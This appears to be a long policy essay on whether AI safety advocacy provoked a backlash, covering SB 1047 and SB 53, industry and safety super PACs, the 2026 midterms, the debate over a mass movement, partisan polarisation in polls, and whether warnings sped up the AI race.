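In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten finds this objection unbelievable and blames the veto on wealthy donors, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Supporters of a defeated bill have reason to suspect improper influence, and nobody has shown that Conway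 changed Newsom's mind.

Newsom's later actions fit his letter better than Astral Codex Ten expected. The blog took his appointment of an expert panel that included Li as a sign that nothing would follow. But the panel reported in June 2025, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but California had no such law before.

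Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration, suggested in 2024 that advocates break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53 looks a lot like what he suggested, so a narrower first bill might have met less resistance. But Newsom promised to act when he vetoed SB 1047, and without that promise he might have felt no pressure to sign anything. SB 1047 doesn't look like a backfire in California itself.

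The bill's effects outside California are harder to judge. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that the bill had "inspired a national movement". It probably inspired opponents to organise too, by showing AI investors that a single state could threaten their business.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to shut out smaller rivals. Critics of AI risk advocacy say that big AI companies spread fear of catastrophe to bring this about. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in a June 2023 essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"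 and blamed it for most of the new state regulation.

This charge depends on advocacy more directly than anything else the opponents have done, since nobody can call a warning insincere until someone has given it. Advocates also made the charge easier to believe. Andreessen's essay came out a week after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Their signatures made the statement famous but also let critics present it as the companies' work.

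OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is good evidence against the general charge that AI risk advocacy is a plot by the big companies. Astral Codex Ten complains that the bill's opponents kept calling it a big-company plot anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million in AI company shares after critics said they gave him a conflict of interest, but the accusations continued.

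Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It tentatively supported SB 1047 after Wiener amended it, endorsed SB 53 and later became the main funder of a political network that campaigns for safety rules. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they bind Anthropic and spare the small startups that Sacks said he was defending. However, a large company can afford to comply, and strict rules may reassure the customers it wants, so Anthropic could profit from the laws even if it believes its warnings.

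The charge can hurt even groups that take no company money, because people who suspect a hidden commercial motive tend to resist the whole message. Open conflict with the industry seems to be the best remedy. Astral Codex Ten describes how socialist magazines became friendlier during the fight over SB 1047, apparently because they saw advocates oppose Silicon Valley billionaires. Ball warned at the time that an alliance with trade unions and other critics of technology could turn AI safety into a general "anti-AI" movement. The industry may have pushed advocates in that direction by fighting a bill that several technology companies could have accepted.

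### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a pro-industry network launched in August 2025, is made up of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its biggest donors are Marc Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $100 million or more reported at its launch probably included pledges. Six months later, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) put donations at $50 million.

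The network's leaders said at the launch that advocacy had provoked them. Fortune (2025) quotes their warning of a "vast force" trying to slow down AI, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that one of their goals was to counter "doomer" voices. These statements are weaker evidence than they sound, because people raising money for a political fight have good reason to exaggerate the strength of their opponents.

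Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, makes the stronger case. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says the network was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws, without which "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". He knows the people involved, but his explanation is also partly about business. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a dispute over safety, the two companies compete for the same customers, and one of OpenAI's leaders pays for the network.

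Cryptocurrency offers the best evidence that business interest alone would have produced something similar. By May 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had put $47 million into Fairshake, a super PAC that supports pro-crypto politicians (Fortune, 2024). The firm did this because hostile regulators were threatening its investments, even though no movement was warning that crypto could end humanity. That November, Fairshake took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto. Leading the Future copied the approach and hired Josh Vlasto, who had advised Fairshake, to help run it.

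The table sets the main threats to the industry beside what its allies did at the time.

| Date | Threat from regulation | Action by the industry's allies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SB 1047 passes the California Senate | Andreessen Horowitz is already funding Fairshake |
| June to September 2024 | SB 1047 reaches the governor | Letters and lobbying, then the veto |
| June and July 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill | A proposed ban on state AI laws fails in the US Senate |
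| August 2025 | SB 53 is close to passing | Leading the Future launches |
| September to November 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53; Wiener and Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, run for Congress | Leading the Future promises to defeat Bores |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | President Trump orders officials to challenge state AI laws |

The network launched 11 months after SB 1047 was vetoed, but less than two months after the industry's allies failed to get Congress to block state laws. This also gave it time to prepare for the 2026 midterm elections. The timing suggests that SB 1047 alone did not provoke the network, and that investors turned to elections once lobbying had failed to protect them.

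Advocates still influenced the timing. The failure in Congress was urgent because California and New York were about to pass safety laws that advocates had helped to write. Without those bills, the investors would probably have built a similar network later, perhaps in response to laws on jobs, children or data centres.

### Overriding state laws

The push for federal pre-emption, which would stop states from making their own AI rules, continued after the Senate's vote in July 2025. In late 2025 Republican leaders tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance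 on the campaign trail* (2026).

Safety advocates wrote only a small part of the laws in question, although Sacks's complaint about Anthropic implies that they brought this opposition on themselves. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and most covered topics such as deepfakes, chatbots and automated hiring. In his order, Trump used the example of a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which is unrelated to extinction risk. Companies that sell the same product in 50 states would have wanted one set of rules even if no legislator had been worried about superintelligence.

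Advocates may have affected which state rules Trump was willing to exempt. His order asks for a national law that would leave state rules on child safety alone, but it doesn't protect rules on catastrophic risk. The fight over SB 1047 may have made catastrophic risk look like a partisan cause, or politicians may simply not want to be seen overriding laws that protect children.

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws has not been popular. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the larger threat to state rules is still an act of Congress. Whether such an act would hurt the advocates' cause depends on what replaced the state rules, because a strong national law could protect people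 better than a few state ones.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode (formerly Encode Justice). OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and the subpoena demanded private messages, including some about SB 53. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute and a watchdog called The Midas Project.

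Calvin made his subpoena public in October and called it intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, so it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. Encode said Musk was not paying. Kwon's reply explains the questions about Encode's links to Musk, but it is much less clear why the lawsuit required Encode's messages about a California safety bill. Some people inside OpenAI were also uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

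Advocacy clearly caused this reaction, since OpenAI had no other reason to send legal demands to such small organisations. But their opposition to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business seems to have provoked it. That campaign had little to do with warnings of extinction. The subpoenas took up the groups' time and forced them to pay legal fees, a considerable burden for organisations with a handful of staff. They did not silence Encode. Calvin was still one of the industry's most quoted critics in the summer of 2026, and the publicity made OpenAI look like a bully.

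### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first major fight was over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Bores announced his campaign in October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, and the network promised the next month to stop him. It presented this as retaliation for the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill he had sponsored. Advocacy determined the target here, since without the bill the network would have had little reason to single him out in a crowded primary.

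The attack drew in a great deal of money on his side. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had set up a rival network called Public First, and Anthropic became its largest known backer. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, an article that Encode reposted, reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, while Public First and other groups spent more than $18 million for him:

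18 ÷ 8 = 2.25

Bores's supporters spent at least $2.25 for every dollar of attack advertising. In June 2026 he came a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attack lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. If he is right, the industry made its own target better known. But Calvin was an ally of Bores, and the comparison doesn't show how Bores would have done without the attack. Bores had been in the race for only a few weeks when the attack began, and little-known candidates often gain support as a campaign goes on. Polls during the race did not settle the matter either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* describes one poll from each network, and only Public First's had Bores in the lead.

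The attack probably raised his profile, at least by attracting the $18 million. Nobody knows whether the attack advertisements themselves won him any votes.

The industry gained little from Bores's defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda. He also supports a halt to building data centres, which Bores did not support. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores. Leading the Future can't claim much credit for Lasher's victory, since he was the favourite and received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

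Kovacevich told Politico that Bores's supporters were trying to spin an embarrassing loss. He also thinks such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that they will become targets if they regulate AI without the industry's consent. This effect could be large but hard to see, because legislators who drop bills out of fear don't announce it. The visible evidence points against such an effect. Fiefia campaigned openly against AI super PACs and won his primary for the Utah state Senate on the same day that Bores lost. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else.

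### What the money bought in November 2026

By November the industry's opponents were outspending it. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from pro-industry super PACs and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger regulation. The second figure includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign against the political power of AI companies and get money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Ball had hoped the safety movement would avoid roughly these alliances.

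Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, concluded that industry groups had "fallen flat" while safety groups "won big". Hashim is right about the industry groups. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

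Hashim treats South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three and reports that it lost them all. They probably differ because of timing and definition. Hashim was writing the morning after the election, when the Montana race was still too close to call. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the network's spending in the North Carolina race as support for the Republican in her primary.

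Groups like these can still advertise a high success rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $1.2 million on two Texas candidates whose primaries were never close. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much this flatters the record of Fairshake, the network's model. Fairshake won all 74 of the races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

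(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) ≈ 91%

10 ÷ 18 ≈ 56%

The second half of Hashim's verdict needs more qualification, because the safety groups' results depended heavily on party. The table uses the races Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

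Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 candidates. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by the industry group Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats. The 10 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed all lost, but nine of them were Republicans.

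The same problem affects a finding in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which rated members of Congress on their support for AI. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by publication, 13 were rated as AI "boosters". This would be evidence that supporting AI hurt Republicans' chances only if boosters were less common among those who kept their seats, and the article doesn't give that figure.

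Voters clearly rejected data centres, voting against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can worry about costs, water and power without believing in catastrophic risk, so the industry's losses are poor evidence that AI risk advocacy persuaded the public. The losses do show that the industry's spending failed to protect it from a public that disliked it for other reasons.

The result matters most for its effect on lawmakers. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less, and thinks a national law with tough safety standards and narrower pre-emption could pass in early 2027. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If Hashim is right, the opposition that advocates helped to provoke will have weakened itself within about 18 months.

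That forecast could easily prove wrong. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and it says it is committed to several election cycles and that 2028 "will show who actually cares". Opponents of abortion rights and same-sex marriage also lost many early fights. The safety side relies on one company, Anthropic, for much of its strength, because Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. That money gives critics better evidence for the charge of regulatory capture than they had in 2023, and it could stop if Anthropic's interests change. Two weeks after the election, the Center for AI Safety was publicly attacking Anthropic.

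### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026 The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building a system to track people who oppose the rapid development of AI. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that the company watches for activists near its executives and protests near its buildings, tries to predict incidents, and sometimes reports suspects to the police before any crime. *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* (Loupia, 2026) adds that an outside firm specialising in risk detection helped build the system.

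Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so its account comes from its job advertisements and interviews with its senior security officials. These are good evidence of what the company intends, but a job advertisement can't show how much monitoring takes place or whether it covers lawful protesters who have made no threats. Loupia was passing on the Prospect's findings, and Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, covered the same story, so the number of headlines is a poor guide to how well the claims are supported.

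Any company would have tightened its security after the alleged threat to OpenAI's staff in 2025 and the firebombing of Altman's home. The violent fringe therefore explains the monitoring better than the warnings or the lawful marches do. But the monitoring may still harm lawful groups. Someone who has posted on PauseAI's open server might reasonably wonder whether a security analyst is reading it, and decide not to attend the next protest.

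This deterrent effect is as hard to measure as the one animal rights campaigners described after the 2006 terrorism law. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters ten weeks after the Prospect's report, but there is no record of how many others were deterred.

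## Does building a mass movement put existing public support at risk?

Polls do not yet show that efforts to build a mass movement have reduced public support for AI safety. The bigger danger is that limits on AI become one party's cause, as climate policy did in the United States. Americans in both parties still want safety rules, but they disagree about slowing AI down.

### The case against a movement

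Anton Leicht makes the fullest case against a movement in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks AI safety has two assets, broad public support for regulation and credible experts, and that a popular movement would endanger both.

He argues that members of a movement unite behind a specific demand and judge progress by whether they win it, so changing it can feel like betrayal. AI policy has to change often because the technology does. He writes that a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying, but there is no similar way to check whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

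Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI would attract few people, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Those members could then set the movement's direction, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that do little about severe risks.

His third worry is astroturfing, which means presenting a funded and directed campaign as a spontaneous one. A senator who hears from 5,000 callers cares less about their votes than about the many other people who may feel the same. If she learns that donors paid to organise the callers, she may ignore them, along with people who would have called anyway.

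His last worry is that protesters would discredit research and policy groups, especially where the same donors fund both. He prefers organisations that speak for one group of people on one issue, such as the youth group Encode.

### Can a movement change its demands?

Stop AI fits Leicht's description well. It demands that governments destroy existing models, which becomes harder to imagine as more people come to rely on them.

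PauseAI has partly avoided the problem by asking for a halt to whichever systems are most capable at the time. It agrees with Leicht that a movement needs one clear demand, but says it would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. It is unclear whether its members would do the same.

The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, one of Leicht's own examples, helps his opponents' case because it united people with very different motives behind one demand and won. Leicht says AI safety has no goal that ambitious, but an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence is about as simple and ambitious as leaving the EU. His objection is stronger against people who want a movement to campaign for detailed technical rules, which will need revising every year or two.

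He is also right that members may struggle to recognise success. If a company stopped releasing its strongest models and used them only internally, campaigners might celebrate even though the danger had not fallen.

### Fragile gains and side roads

Supporters of a movement reply that relying on insiders is risky too. President Trump reversed Biden's executive order on AI, and Transformer notes that by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Social Change Lab concluded that most AI safety advocacy had been slow, led by experts and cut off from public energy. It thinks a movement could apply the pressure needed to make companies and governments as cautious as the public wants. A change of government can undo what insiders achieve, but these reversals don't show that a movement would have protected those gains.

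Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. That campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and about 30 more to end slavery itself, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

Other supporters think that wider concerns can lead people to care about severe risks. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people who worry about jobs or surveillance may still "believe in Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, a podcaster who briefly worked for the Center for AI Safety, says advocates must "take side roads" to reach their destination. McCoy adds that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups that show up will shape the laws.

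Leicht argues that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will drop the one that matters most. The magazine replies that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so the issue may need allies to be considered at all. That is a fair reply, but there is little evidence that one worry leads to another. The closest experiment, by Hoes and Gilardi, tested the opposite direction and found that headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. None of the message tests measured whether worry about jobs makes people more worried about losing control of AI.

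A coalition also needs a shared aim. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups could disagree about tactics because they all wanted to slow global warming. She wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on a single goal. Striking Hollywood writers, residents opposing a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence do not yet share one.

### Data centres as a test of capture

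Local opposition to data centres is the closest thing to a popular movement against the AI industry. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that it has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, and it won almost every local ballot measure in November. Schneier and Sanders' *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) says the opposition crosses party lines. Safety advocates are few by comparison, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* argues that they need allies if they want a mass movement.

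Masley, a writer who corrects misconceptions about AI's environmental impact and also worries about advanced AI, doubts that data centre opponents are useful allies. He cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, and very few gave a reason that resembled AI safety.

Local bans may also do little to slow AI. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley thinks developers train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and knows of no ban that has stopped any of those sites. Fewer data centres would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users.

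Masley's most worrying point is that voters may see a ban on data centres as the toughest position a candidate can take on AI. A politician who supports one could then claim to have dealt with the problem, and a later bill to regulate the most dangerous models would look unnecessary. This is the capture that Leicht predicted, although Masley calls his own views speculative and has no example of a ban displacing a safety law.

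Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill is evidence against capture, because it is populist and still addresses extinction risk. It would combine a national moratorium on data centres with a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from "existential risks", according to the summary quoted in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*. Masley himself thinks that a national moratorium with strong export controls could slow AI in a way that local bans can't. But a clause about existential risk would be easy to drop in negotiations, especially if most supporters of the legislation care mainly about their electricity bills.

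The two camps can also end up backing rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat the candidate Sanders had endorsed.

Concern about the power of AI companies may be a better basis for an alliance. Schneier and Sanders worry that the fight over data centres obscures that issue, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes building a coalition around it in unions, churches and town halls. Moving a data centre to the next county doesn't help people who fear billionaires or people who fear superintelligence, but rules that bind a few large companies would help both groups.

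### What the 99–1 vote shows

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht uses the vote as his main example of what public support can achieve when it looks genuine. He thinks opposition reached senators through figures such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. In his view, the ban's supporters had no good answer because they couldn't dismiss the opposition as a paid campaign.

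The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, reached a deal with Blackburn on a weaker version. She withdrew her support, and Cruz then voted to remove his own proposal, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Removing the ban took 51 votes. If all 47 Democrats and their independent allies opposed it, they needed only four Republicans:

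47 + 4 = 51

Those few Republicans had several reasons to object. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some thought their states already had valuable AI rules and some disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Blackburn said the ban could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Maria Cantwell, the amendment's Democratic co-sponsor, spoke about robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk.

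The opposition was also well organised. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* describes state attorneys general, governors and advocacy groups across the political spectrum opposing the ban. Senators took the opposition seriously even though these groups were openly involved, so the vote gives little support to the idea that support counts only when it looks spontaneous. Leicht could reply that governors and attorneys general have their own voters and nobody could accuse them of working for AI safety donors. He says in a footnote that PauseAI's part in the fight was tiny compared with Bannon's. The vote therefore shows that a broad coalition can win without a safety movement leading it, but not what would have happened if one had.

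The vote did not settle the question. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would block state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In late November the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to override the states (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Large, loosely connected coalitions seem better at blocking a bill than at agreeing on what should replace it.

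### Paid videos and the charge of astroturfing

Sponsored videos are a more direct test of Leicht's fear, because they involve AI safety money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, ControlAI received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million:

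1,600,000 ÷ 8,000 = 200

ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular science series *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced video creators for eight weeks, during which at least 60% of their output must be about AI's effects on society.

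Paying for a video isn't astroturfing if viewers know who paid. The sponsors don't seem to control what creators believe. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The fellowship is more open to the charge of astroturfing, since viewers are more likely to miss a grant to a creator than a sponsor named in the video.

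Opponents have made the accusation Leicht predicted. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen dismissing warnings about AI as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

It is much less clear that the accusation has worked. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after more than a year of sponsored videos, about eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll drew its 2,140 participants from a panel designed to represent the whole country, so an advocacy group could not have packed it with its own supporters. A senator who distrusts the callers can check what they say against a poll like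 this one.

Polls measure what people think about AI better than they measure how many would change their vote over it. A lawmaker has to judge how many votes are at stake from calls, meetings and election results, and calls are the easiest of these for a funded campaign to produce. Sponsored activism could therefore make lawmakers doubt how strongly people care, even if they trust the polls on what people think. Only interviews with lawmakers or their staff could show whether this has happened.

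### Are experts safer without a movement?

Insiders have damaged AI safety's reputation without protesters' involvement. Leicht cites the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a hard blow to the cause. Bankman-Fried was an insider and a major donor to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety research. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil", meaning effective altruists. AI safety may therefore have less credibility to protect than Leicht thinks.

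A mass movement would add risks, since journalists already confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. Leicht is right that the danger grows when one donor funds both street protest and policy research. Groups with a narrow focus may reduce that danger, but they still face suspicion about their funding, as OpenAI's subpoena to Encode showed.

### How climate change became a party issue

Party division could do more damage than any of this. In the 1990s Republicans and Democrats gave fairly similar answers to questions about climate change, but within two decades they were far apart.

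The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change largely in reaction to hearing Democrats call for action. Most people don't study climate science, so they rely on party cues, signals about which party supports an idea. Merkley and Stecula analysed years of American news coverage and found that Democratic politicians were prominent in it, while organised climate sceptics got less attention than popular accounts suggest.

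A movement can lose the support of half the country without saying anything offensive, because its most famous supporters belong to one party. AI safety advocates have tried to avoid this. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders among the endorsers of a shared declaration on AI. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group must avoid climate-style polarisation "at all costs".

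But advocates don't control which politicians take up their cause. Sanders sponsors the data centre moratorium, and President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Voters in each party now have a well-known leader to follow on this issue.

### Why AI had not divided voters

The survey of 11,418 people that found widespread pessimism about AI and work also included an experiment on political messages, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In October and November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, or to read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and could choose one of three petitions to sign.

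| Statement | Change in support for intervention | Change in willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The title says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", but only the optimistic and balanced statements did that. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what advocates say, made people want government action without making them more willing to sign a petition. Only about 3% of participants signed one on the website, though 43% had said they would.

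The statements also brought people's views closer together, mostly by changing the minds of those who had started out with the opposite view. People willing to sign a petition shifted towards the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties ignored AI because they look for issues that divide voters, and AI didn't. A follow-up with 2,991 participants about two months later found no lasting effect on policy preferences.

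This is somewhat encouraging for advocates, but the statements were about jobs, not extinction, and came from an unknown politician. If party cues are what divide people, the experiment left out the most important factor. It also took place before Trump returned to office and before AI became a major election issue. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registers a trial that will test whether people answer differently after thinking about their economic or cultural identity. The trial has no published results yet, and with 600 to 800 participants it can reliably detect only fairly large effects.

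### Where the parties differ now

In American polls, the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. Gallup asked about safety rules in 2025. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (May 2026) reported views on the public interest and on working with other countries. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram covered a June poll by AIPI, a group that advocates regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the September poll.

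| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise protecting the public interest | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Require a formal review of AI models | AIPI, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Coordinate regulation with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 points |
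| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The polls used different samples and wording, so the smaller differences between gaps mean little. But the general pattern is plausible. Republicans support safety checks almost as much as Democrats do, and in a May poll of Republican voters by the advocacy group ARI (2026), 85% supported independent audits of advanced AI companies. Republicans are less willing than Democrats to slow down or to rely on other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Even so, they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of China.

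Neither party has a consistent lead on AI yet. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a September poll that gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI, but two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% chose neither party when given that option.

Democrats' and Republicans' views of AI companies have diverged faster. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties saw the companies about equally favourably in 2024, but Democrats have since turned sharply against them while Republicans have become more favourable. The change coincided with a Republican administration that embraced the industry, which seems a likelier cause than anything PauseAI did.

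Party division may therefore depend more on what a movement demands than on whether one is built. To support PauseAI's treaty, Republicans would have to accept a slowdown, cooperation with other countries and the loss of a lead over China. They could support independent audits without accepting any of these, though few people would march for audits.

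## Have warnings about AI sped up the race to build it?

Warnings that AI could be catastrophic have probably sped up the race to build it, mainly because some of the people who took them seriously founded DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead the race today. There is much less evidence that warnings have made governments build faster. Large technology companies were already bidding for AI researchers in 2012, so someone would have built powerful AI anyway, though perhaps some years later.

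Warnings could speed up the race in four ways. They could advertise AI's power to investors and governments. They could lead worried people to start their own laboratories, hoping to build AI more carefully than others would. They could persuade people that the remedy is to build AI before a rival does. Finally, they could lead to a badly designed pause, which could push work to less careful developers or cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended. No government has imposed a pause, so any harm from one is still a forecast.

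### Does fear attract money?

At least once, a warning about AI has brought money to a company developing it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a lunch around 2012 between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

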